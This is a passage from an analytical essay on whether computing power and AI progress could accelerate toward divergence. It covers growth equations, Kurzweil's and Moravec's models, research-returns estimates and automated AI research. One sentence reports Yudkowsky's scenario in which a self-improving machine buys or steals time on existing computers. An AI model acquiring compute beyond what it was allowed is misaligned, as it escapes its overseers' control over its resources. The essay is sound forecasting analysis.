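If T falls in a straight line, it reaches zero at a definite date and growth diverges there. Each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time. If the first doubling takes 18 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time, they all fit into 15 years. Under double exponential growth, the doubling times also shrink, but by a smaller percentage each time, eventually in roughly the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of those fractions grows without limit, so growth does not diverge at any finite date.

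A single equation shows when a feedback loop leads to divergence:

dC/dt = aC^(1+e)

Here C is computing power, a is a positive constant, and e is a number that measures how strongly the growth rate responds to C (it has nothing to do with 2.718). Dividing by C gives a proportional growth rate of aC^e. When e is zero, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. When e is below zero, the rate falls as C rises and the doubling time lengthens. When e is above zero, the solution is

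C = (e × a × (D − t))^(−1/e)

which becomes infinite at the date D. The doubling time is then about 0.69 × e × (D − t), a straight line down to zero.

Any positive e produces a divergence, but a smaller e postpones it. If computing power doubles in a year today, the divergence is about 14 years away with e = 0.1 and about 144 years away with e = 0.01. Double exponential growth is eventually faster than growth with e = 0 and slower than growth with any positive e, and it never diverges. Its growth rate rises with the logarithm of C, so each doubling of C adds a fixed amount to the rate, whereas under divergent growth each doubling multiplies the rate by a fixed factor. Showing that better computers help people design better computers is therefore not enough to establish divergence. A forecaster also needs to know how much they help and whether the effect continues as the technology advances.

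### A worked example

If the doubling time was two years in 1980 and one year in 1995, which is roughly how Moravec and Bostrom saw the trend in the late 1990s, a forecaster in 1995 could continue the trend in three ways. The doubling time could stay at one year. It could keep halving every 15 years, which gives (15/ln 2) × (2^(s/15) − 1) doublings in the s years after 1995. Or it could keep falling by a fifteenth of a year (about 24 days) each year, which gives 15 × ln(15/(15 − s)) doublings. This last formula has e of about 0.096 and reaches infinity in 2010.

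| Year | Doublings since 1995 if the doubling time stays at one year | If it halves every 15 years | If it falls in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 2000 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| 2005 | 10.0 | 12.7 | 16.5 |
| 2009 | 14.0 | 19.7 | 40.6 |
| 2010 | 15.0 | 21.6 | infinite |

In 1998, when Moravec published his table, the diverging curve would have been 27 per cent above the constant-rate exponential. By 2000 it would have been a little over twice the constant-rate exponential and about 1.4 times the double exponential. Test suites could disagree by a factor of two, so nobody could have told the three curves apart with Moravec's data, even if every machine had been perfectly typical of its year.

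The earlier data would not have helped much to tell the curves apart. Between 1980 and 1995 the double exponential gives 10.8 doublings and the diverging curve 10.4, a difference of about a third in computing power after fifteen years. Even a single jump in the growth rate is hard to rule out. If the doubling time had been exactly two years until early 1989 and exactly one year afterwards, computing power would have stayed within a factor of 1.9 of the diverging curve through the whole period. A forecaster could therefore have had fifteen years of decent measurements and still not have known whether computing power would keep doubling every year or become infinite in 2010.

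By 2005, diverging growth would have multiplied computing power since 1995 by about 91,000, double exponential growth by about 6,700, and yearly doubling by about 1,000. Nordhaus's estimate for 1995 to 2006 implies just under nine doublings in ten years, or a factor of a little over 400. Yearly doubling, the only one of the three with no further acceleration, came closest but was still too fast.

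### Kurzweil's double exponential

The best-known claim that computing follows an accelerating curve comes from Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He plotted the speed per thousand inflation-adjusted dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic chart, and the points curved upward. By his account, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. These figures leave a gap after 1966 that includes 1975–1985, the slowest post-war decade in Nordhaus's series.

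Kurzweil gives a formula for his curve. If P is the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys in year y, then

log₁₀ P = 6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11

This is a double exponential whose doubling time halves about every 57 years. The doubling time would be about four years in 1900, 27 months in 1950 and 14 months in 2000. It should then have fallen to 12 months by 2015 and 10 to 11 months by 2026. The prices that Grace collected imply an average of about 17 months between 1997 and 2015, and the figure for recent AI supercomputers is about 30 months. Doubling times vary with the hardware measured, but neither figure suggests that they kept shrinking on his schedule.

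Kurzweil also offers a model to explain the shape of the curve. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because people use computers to design better ones. W then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time. So in this model, the feedback loop that people usually cite as the cause of acceleration doesn't shorten the doubling time.

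The acceleration comes from growth in spending on computers. Kurzweil assumes that this spending, N, grows exponentially and independently, and that knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to N × V. The growth rate of W then rises in step with N. If spending levelled off, so would the growth rate, and the double exponential would become an ordinary one. This is a serious weakness in a forecast for a whole century, because spending on computers can't outgrow the rest of the economy for ever.

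The 2001 essay also contains an algebra error. Its final formula for V has the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which Kurzweil calls a double exponential. But this equals b^(cd × t²), so the exponent grows only with the square of time, and the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling at regular intervals. The *Singularity is Near Appendix*, from his 2005 book, sets out the equations again, and there the solution is a double exponential. The error shows how easily one kind of acceleration can be mistaken for another, but it doesn't affect the curve he fitted to the data.

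Kurzweil does not predict divergence. He writes that "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that growth will only appear infinite to people with our present limitations. His singularity is the stage at which change becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. Nothing on the growth curve marks that stage, so its date depends on a judgement about how much change people can follow. His claim that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001 barely requires super-exponential growth, since a rate of progress that doubles every ten years would bring about 15,000.

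### S-shaped curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected that growth in nature and in markets follows S-shaped curves, and that an apparent exponential is the early part of such a curve. Rabbits in a new habitat, for example, multiply freely until food and space run short. The usual equation is dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the population, r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While N is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential.

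The ceiling is hard for a forecaster to detect early. When N has reached an eighth of K, three doublings short of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 12.5 per cent below its starting value, so a doubling time that began at 12 months would still be under 14. As the comparison of test suites showed, a change of that size can easily go unnoticed in measurements of computer performance.

Modis also criticised Kurzweil for presenting the R² of his fits as a sign of their quality. R² measures how much of the variation in the data a fitted curve accounts for. When a quantity has risen by many powers of ten, almost any rising curve accounts for nearly all of the variation, so an R² close to 1 is weak evidence that the curve has the right shape.

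Kurzweil had already responded to the S-curve argument in his 2001 essay. He accepted that each individual technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit, so computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He counted five technologies so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He thought technology faces no shortage of resources comparable to the rabbits', because each generation of tools helps to make the next and human ingenuity keeps supplying new ideas.

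He has a point against the simplest version of the objection. The doubling time on a single S-curve lengthens from the start, so one curve can't explain a century in which it shortened overall. A succession of S-curves can explain it, but the succession need not accelerate or even continue. That depends on whether the next technology is ready in time and how fast it improves, and four past changes of technology are not many to generalise from. In the four decades after 1945, computers moved from tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. These changes kept growth going but didn't make it faster, since Nordhaus found that the doubling time lengthened over that period.

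### Statistical tests on six long series

Curve-fitting by eye had suggested something similar before Kurzweil's essay. In the March 1998 commentary by Hanson and others on Moravec's paper, Sandberg reported that he had tried to fit the data to a hyperbolic curve, which diverges, and that it seemed to be "just superexponential". He gave no details and added a smiley to the remark.

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested this on six series, which measure performance and performance per dollar for data storage, bandwidth and speed of calculation. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting technologies, so each series traces the best performance available at the time. They also accounted for the fact that a technology above the trend one year will probably still be above it the next,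 which an ordinary regression ignores.

The curve they fitted is the solution of dC/dt = aC^(1+e) in another notation, so growth is exponential if e is zero, slower than exponential if e is negative, and divergent if e is positive. In all six series, e was above zero by a statistically significant amount. The doubling times therefore shrank, and extending the fitted lines gave a date of divergence for each series. But they judged the margins of error much too large for those dates to mean anything.

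They then tried two other shapes, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at a break. They compared the curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, since a curve with more parameters can fit almost any data. The pair of exponentials scored better than the diverging curve in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse in four. All the differences were too small to show which shape was right, because the curves are almost identical over the period with data, although they differ greatly beyond it.

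The only firm conclusion was that a single exponential does not fit. This supports premise 1 less than it seems to. A pair of exponentials changes pace once, with a constant doubling time before and after the change, and Nordhaus found such a break around the Second World War, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. A single exponential can therefore fail to fit a series that starts in the nineteenth century because of that one change in the 1940s. Nagy and colleagues do not favour the pair of exponentials as a forecast, since a model that allows one unexplained break gives no reason to rule out another. They also warn that curves chosen because they fit the past may predict badly.

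Theory doesn't settle the choice either. In an appendix they suppose that an innovation has many separate requirements and arrives when the last of them is met. With some further assumptions about cost, growth can then be slower than exponential, exponential or faster, depending on how the waiting times are distributed. They also note that some of Kurzweil's equations have solutions that diverge, which he passed over in favour of the double exponential. His model would diverge if V rose slightly faster than in proportion to W, and he called strict proportionality a conservative assumption.

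### The population equation of 1960

Felten writes that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the human population did so for a very long time, as its annual growth rate rose from 0.001 per cent to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 per cent. Christiano was right, and population is also the best example of what can happen to a diverging fit.

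In a 1960 article in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date on which the world's population would become infinite. Ordinary models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people, unlike fruit flies, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment and grow faster. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes their growth rule in the same form as dC/dt = aC^(1+e). Von Foerster's group fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found e to be about 1.

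When e is 1, the population is inversely proportional to the time left before the divergence, so each doubling takes half of the remaining time. The fit was close, with a typical error of 7 per cent over two thousand years, and the calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

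According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the equation's forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s were closer than many demographic projections. Umpleby lists a September 1987 sequel in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Around 1993, halfway to the date, the real population began to fall behind the equation. For 2020 the equation gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the actual number. When the date arrived there were about 8.3 billion, going by the figure in TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

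The model had stopped working long before 1993. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) quotes a Popular Science interview in which the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the peak of the growth rate in the early 1960s, just after von Foerster's article appeared. According to the equation, growth should have risen from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.9 per cent in 1993, but it was falling for most of that time. The population stayed close to the curve because it grew faster in the 1960s than the equation required, and the slower growth that followed took decades to cancel that lead. Anyone who compared only the total population with the forecast would have thought the model worked for thirty years, though the growth rate showed its failure much sooner. For the same reason, it is better to test a claim that hardware is accelerating by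 comparing successive doubling times than by checking whether the latest machine lies near the curve.

UA.News calls the model exponential, but an exponential model would not have given a date for divergence. At the 1960 growth rate, the population would have kept doubling about every 47 years.

The equation failed because people began having fewer children, so a larger population no longer meant faster growth. Birth rates fell without the famine that pessimists expected and well before the world ran out of room. Growth also had a biological limit, regardless of how people behaved. One year before the predicted date, the equation requires the population to double in six months, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. The statistical margin of five and a half years didn't account for either problem, because it measured only how precisely the data fixed the date if the equation was correct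 and stayed correct.

Von Foerster probably didn't believe in the date. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that his article was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster, a pioneer of the study of self-regulating systems, expected something to hold the population in check. Von Foerster's article called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to IBTimes UK, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then.

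Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found a diverging pattern only from about 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Extrapolating that pattern gives 2030, almost the same date as the 1960 extrapolation, so more data would not have exposed the problem. But he thinks this diverging growth has ended and predicts that population will peak around 2030. That prediction also extrapolates a fitted curve and deserves similar caution.

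### How far a trend can be extended

In 1997, Bostrom would not extrapolate Moore's law more than about fifteen years ahead. He said computing power might well go on doubling after 2012, but nobody could use the law to argue that it would. He expected silicon technology as it then existed to reach its physical limits in about 2007, and although he listed several possible successors, the past trend could not show which would work or when. Beyond fifteen years, he wrote, a forecaster has to look at what is physically possible and accept a wider range of dates. The range is wider because knowing that a machine is physically feasible doesn't tell a forecaster when anyone will build it.

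Later work gives some support to a limit of this kind. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that technological progress is forecastable, but that the typical error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rises roughly with the square of the number of years ahead. If a ten-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of two, a twenty-year forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of about 16. Not knowing which of several curves is right, as in the worked example, adds to this uncertainty.

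Obstacles to progress, such as rising costs, are no easier to extrapolate than progress itself. In 1997 Bostrom put the cost of a modern chip factory at over 2 billion dollars, and Nagy and colleagues quote a 2004 estimate that the cost was doubling every three years. At that rate, a factory in 2026 would cost well over a trillion dollars, but the most advanced ones cost tens of billions.

Physics sets firm limits, though they are a long way off. The Bekenstein bound caps the information that a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy. Bostrom pointed out that expanding into space would not sustain exponential growth, because nothing travels faster than light and so the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time. The doubling time of such a volume keeps lengthening, from about 26 years after the first century to about 260 years after the first millennium.

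Kurzweil acknowledged such limits but said that, according to his models, computing would not approach them in the twenty-first century. But under his fitted formula, a thousand dollars would buy about 10^58 calculations per second in 2100. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter, with its entire mass turned into energy for computing, could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Kurzweil's curve passes that figure around 2090, and by 2100 his thousand-dollar computer would need to convert some 40,000 tonnes of matter into energy.

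## Testing whether faster computers speed up the design of computers

Kurzweil's curve reaches those levels only if something keeps shortening the doubling time for a century. One possible cause is premise 2 of the hardware argument, that better computers help people design better computers. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, so hardly anyone doubts that this feedback loop exists. People disagree about how strong it is and whether it can outpace the growing difficulty of improving chips.

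### Yudkowsky's scenario and Hanson's objections

Yudkowsky described the simplest form of the loop in 1996, when he was 17, in an online essay called "Staring into the Singularity". Human researchers double the performance of computers every two years, and at that rate he expected computers to match the human brain around 2035. Suppose that computers then take over the research and double their own speed in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling, which is also two years' work for them, takes one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to four, so computing power becomes infinite after four years. Yudkowsky called this projection pessimistic because it assumes that machines only get faster and their thinking doesn't otherwise improve.

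This is the case where e equals 1 in the equation for divergence. It assumes that machines do all the research, that a machine that runs twice as fast does research twice as fast, that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last, and that no step takes a fixed amount of calendar time.

Some readers disputed the premise that computer power was doubling every two years. On the Extropians list in November 1996, Eugene Leitl (1996) replied that it was not, and that the technology was already close to saturation. He expected a jump when machines with many processors became common, then a wait for nanotechnology. He was wrong about saturation, since computing power per dollar kept doubling about every 14 months until 2006 in Nordhaus's data. But he also pointed out that the speed of fetching data from memory was hardly rising, and chip-design programs depend on that speed too.

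Hanson took the scenario more seriously, and in the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues he called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He understood Yudkowsky to mean that the doubling time of hardware depends on how much computation goes into research, but he could not tell whether this meant all computation by humans and computers or only the part devoted to hardware research.

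Hanson thought that neither version matched history. The human population grew enormously over a long period in which computing hardware did not improve at all, and it had tripled since 1930 while the doubling time had not changed to match. He also asked why the calculation left out animal brains. Against the narrower version, he believed that the number of people in hardware research had grown over the previous half century without a proportional effect on the doubling time, but he had no numbers and asked whether anyone did. He doubted that crowds of people working on computers in 1700 would have achieved much, or that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

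Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to make a technical argument. He wrote that as an actual scenario it "does not describe a plausible situation", because nothing justified assuming that the doubling time would hold forever or that machine researchers would have exactly human abilities. The passage also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence, all of which he expected to speed up progress further. He defended only the general principle that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made.

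That principle is too weak to support the conclusion. Kurzweil's model uses the same principle and produces only exponential growth unless spending also rises. Yudkowsky's confidence in a singularity had little to do with chips. In the same message, he wrote that with computing power equal to a human brain's and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years. With a substantial fraction of the Internet at the time, he thought he would need ten. If he was right, the hardware of 1998 was already good enough, and how fast it improved hardly mattered.

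Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, objected to Yudkowsky's description of the people behind Moore's law as "constant, unenhanced minds". Those people were already using computers to lay out chips and simulate them before manufacture, so each generation of chips helped them design the next. Sullivan doubted that engineers could have built the chips of the day without the previous generation, at least not within two years. In his account, people had steadily moved work out of the brain, first using paper to remember some things and then computers to evaluate complicated designs. Having ideas was the obvious next step, but he saw no reason why the result would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

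Sullivan's objection is the most useful of these because it changes what counts as evidence. Engineers were already using faster computers to design the next ones while computing power doubled at a roughly steady rate, so anyone who predicts acceleration has to explain what will make this feedback stronger.

### Moravec's equations

Moravec put the argument into mathematics. His page, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), uses W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and begins with a bold assumption:

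V = exp(W)

Equal additions to knowledge therefore multiply computing power by the same factor. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, which is Moore's law. If computers do all the work instead, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. This continuous version of Yudkowsky's scenario has the solution V = −1/t, which becomes infinite when t reaches zero.

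The version Moravec considered most realistic has people working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them:

dW/dt = 1 + V

Here the 1 stands for people's contribution and V for the computers'. The solution still diverges, with little warning. If people alone would double computing power every two years, computers don't do as much research as people until two years before the divergence. Seven years before it, they contribute a tenth as much as people, and the doubling time has fallen only from 24 months to 22, a change too small to measure reliably. In this model, a steady doubling time is therefore weak evidence against the loop, though it is not evidence for it.

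Moravec admitted that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of innovations that multiply one another's effects, such as a better algorithm, a simpler processor instruction set and denser circuits. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through more of it may take more computing. He therefore tried weaker assumptions, and found that growth still diverges with V = W² but is only exponential with V = W. He found the cases between these two hard to analyse and was surprised that the boundary lay there, since he would have expected such modest assumptions not to produce a divergence.

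In 2003 he replaced the page with a simpler one, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), which puts the boundary at V = W. Any power of W above the first produces a divergence, just as any positive e does. The result therefore depends on the exponent that connects knowledge to computing power, and on the assumption that computers eventually do all the research.

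On the Extropians list, Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating more computers and people would waste some of the effort. Someone replied that a more serious problem was that people doing such exercises were trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. The complaint was fair, and economists had methods for estimating Moravec's exponent.

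### Measuring how much harder chip research has become

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the figures Hanson had wanted two decades earlier. It compares research effort with its results in several industries, calculating the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. It finds that keeping up the doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over that period, density grew by about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously, or a doubling every two years.

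If the doubling time were inversely proportional to the number of researchers, an 18-fold increase would have cut it from two years to about six weeks. Hanson was right, and Yudkowsky was wrong to assume that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Thorstad also uses findings like this one in his case against the singularity hypothesis.

However, the figures do not show that the loop is too weak. Economists often describe research with this equation:

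growth rate of C = a × R^λ × C^(−β)

C is computing power (here, chip density), R is research effort, and a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances.

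For the growth rate to stay constant, the gain from extra effort must exactly cancel the growing difficulty. This happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of C. An 18-fold rise over some 43 years is growth of about 6.7 per cent a year, so

λ/β = 35/6.7, or about 5

This ratio measures the returns to research. Over the whole period, effort doubled about four times and chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of density. The ratio is also equivalent to Moravec's exponent. If λ is 1, the equation amounts to assuming that computing power rises as the fifth power of accumulated knowledge.

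If computers do all the research and their effort is proportional to their computing power, replacing R with C makes the growth rate proportional to C^(λ − β). Growth then diverges if λ/β is greater than 1, and the estimate of 5 is well above that. If λ is 1 and the machines' first doubling takes two years, the whole series of doublings ends after about 4.7 years, compared with four years in Yudkowsky's scenario. If λ is one half, it ends after about eight. The rising research effort needed for each doubling therefore delays the divergence a little but doesn't prevent it on its own.

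The ratio is a rough guide. It is based on chip density, but computing power per dollar rose faster over much of the period, partly because of research that this count of researchers leaves out. The ratio was also estimated from decades of shrinking transistors, so it may be too high for the years ahead, when engineers will be working closer to physical limits. But it would have to fall by about four fifths before the growing difficulty of research alone would stop the loop.

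### How much of the research computers must do

Complete automation is an extreme assumption, but Sullivan's point about the existing loop lets us consider partial automation too. The calculation below is rough arithmetic on the figures above, not a finding of Bloom and colleagues.

Let H be human effort and s the computers' share of research, and let effective research effort be

R = H^(1−s) × C^s

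One per cent more computing power adds s per cent to effective effort. If human effort stays constant, the growth rate of C is proportional to C^(λs − β), so growth diverges when s is greater than β/λ. If returns to research (λ/β) are about 5, computers would seem to need to do only about a fifth of the research for growth to diverge.

That figure assumes that computers contributed nothing during the decades of steady growth. If they did contribute, effective effort rose by more than 18-fold, because the computers were improving much faster than the number of researchers was growing. The same progress then took more effort than it seemed to, and the true returns to research are lower. If s₀ is the computers' share during those decades, then

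β/λ = s₀ + 0.19 × (1 − s₀)

where 0.19 is the growth rate of human effort divided by the growth rate of chip density.

| Computers' share of research while growth was steady | Returns to research (λ/β) | Share needed for divergence if human effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 | 19% |
| 10% | 3.7 | 27% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 39% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 60% |

The share needed is always higher than the share computers had in the late twentieth century. At that time, keeping the doubling time constant required a growing number of researchers, so the computers' contribution was too small to maintain growth by itself, let alone accelerate it. A forecaster who expects the loop to accelerate must therefore show that computers are taking over a larger part of the research, because making them faster at the parts they already do isn't enough.

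Even a smaller increase in the share of research done by computers would shorten the doubling time. If that share rises from zero to a tenth while human effort keeps growing at its historical rate, the doubling time falls from 24 months to about 13 and stays there. Someone who saw it falling might well conclude that computing power was about to diverge, when it was only moving to a faster rate of exponential growth.

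Nobody has measured the computers' share of chip research directly, but Yudkowsky later estimated the effect of faster computers with a thought experiment. In a 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined that Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that revealed none of the technology inside. He didn't work at Intel, but he guessed that computing power would double in about 19 months with the old machines, or 17 with the new ones, instead of 18. Ten years of doubling every 18 months is a hundredfold increase in computing power. If λ is 1 and that increase saves only one month in 18, computers did about 1 per cent of the research. A share of one fifth would have cut the doubling time to about seven months. If his guess is right, the loop was very weak in 2008, close to the first row of the table, and growth would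 not have diverged until computers did about a fifth of the research.

Treating s as constant is also a problem, because the formula then lets cheap computing make up for a shortage of people indefinitely. If some tasks still need a person or a laboratory, those tasks will delay the rest, and more computing power will add less and less. The share s can therefore fall even while the machines improve. It can also rise if programs learn to do those tasks, and at complete automation the condition for divergence holds in every row of the table.

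### Factories, experiments and delays

Even a machine that did all the thinking would have to wait while factories made chips and engineers tested them. An advanced chip spends around three months in the factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Faster thinking can shorten some of these delays, for example by reducing the number of failed designs, but it can't make a chemical process finish a thousand times sooner.

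Fixed delays would prevent computer speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, as it does in Yudkowsky's scenario, but would still allow a very large acceleration. Suppose that the first doubling takes 18 months of thinking, which halves with each doubling, and six months of physical work, which never gets shorter. The doublings then take 24 months, 15, 10.5, and so on, approaching six months. Speed would double 14 times in the first ten years, a factor of about 16,000, compared with a factor of 32 at the old rate.

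Yudkowsky replied to this kind of objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He treats the subject as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a machine improves when it uses its improvements to improve itself. He illustrates why the size of the returns matters with the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and without them the figure would have been below 1. The reaction therefore doubled only every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had been enough to reach 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

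He applies the distinction between prompt and delayed returns to intelligence, without claiming that intelligence behaves like uranium. New chip factories bring delayed returns, while a machine that rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing computers, gets its returns at once. In his explosive scenario, the machine does this first and becomes clever enough to build new hardware quickly by other means. He also describes a "fizzle", in which each gain takes exponentially more computing than the last, and a "combustion", in which machines speed up economic growth gradually. In the fizzle, Moore's law ends partly because faster chips achieve so little more than their predecessors that Intel has no reason to build new factories.

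His fastest route avoids the factories by improving programs on existing computers. It therefore falls outside the hardware argument, because Premise 2 concerns computers that improve computers.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three possible feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, so the same chips achieve more. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more of them. New software can run on existing machines within days or weeks, but new chip designs have to be manufactured, and expanding production requires building factories and their equipment. An acceleration could therefore begin in software and reach the slower loops later. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call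 the paper a rough note and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

The software loop also has bottlenecks. Researchers must often train a model to find out whether an idea works, which takes a lot of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model. If a thousand automated researchers have to share the same chips, many of them will have to wait to run their experiments. It is uncertain how far good judgement can replace experiments, and an attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing was inconclusive.

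Returns to research may also be lower in software than in chips, although the chip technology loop has longer delays. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, while staff numbers at the leading companies grow two- to threefold and the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. Dividing the growth rates, as for chips, gives returns to software research of between 0.9 and 3.3, compared with about 5 for chips. These figures are very rough, but at the lowest of them the software loop would die out even if machines did all the research.

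80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* likewise says that the returns in the software loop could be below 1 but have a good chance of being higher. It reports a March 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson, one of the three Forethought researchers. He thought it most likely that automated research would compress three years of AI progress into one, and possible that it would compress as many as ten. His model includes limits that eventually stop the loop, so the acceleration would not be endless in either case.

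### Measured effects on chip and AI research

AI has had a small measured effect on chip design. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a machine learning system had arranged the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that they said took engineers months. Google has used the method for several generations of its own AI chips. Other researchers disputed the result after finding that older optimisation programs did as well or better. Even if Google is right, the method speeds up only one step in a development process that takes years, and doing that step instantly would save at most the months it used to take.

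In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best. It simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip. It also made an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training by 1 per cent. This is an instance of the loop, because Gemini models helped propose the changes. But it would take about 69 improvements of that size to halve the training time. The result also shows that a large improvement to one part of a process can have little effect on the whole.

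AI companies report much larger effects on their own work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about a report by the AI company Anthropic, the model Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of the programming tool Claude Code. Code output per person had risen eightfold by 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from using chatbots for snippets of code to having agents write and edit whole files.

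But code output is a poor measure of research progress. Programs can be longer than necessary, and researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results. If programming took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the researcher would finish a project about 1.8 times as fast. The code output figures also come from the company whose product they describe.

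An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about 600 dollars in late August. At that rate, a researcher would spend roughly 150,000 dollars over a working year. Much of the rise came in late July and August, and Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart doesn't measure how much research the money bought, but it is good evidence that computers are supplying a larger share of the inputs to AI research, which is the crucial change according to the arithmetic above.

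### Whether the loops can sustain themselves

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to combine such evidence into one test. Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR and eight other economists apply the same kind of growth equation to AI software. They ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stay constant. They distinguish this from an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities reach infinity in a finite time, because an acceleration that sustains itself for a while may still end.

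Whether progress accelerates by itself depends on three elasticities: the returns to research, how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. If the product of the three is greater than 1, progress accelerates by itself, and if it is less than 1, progress slows down unless outside inputs keep growing.

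To quantify this, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into a single score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. On this estimate, the loop is currently too weak to sustain acceleration, though the effect per point has been increasing.

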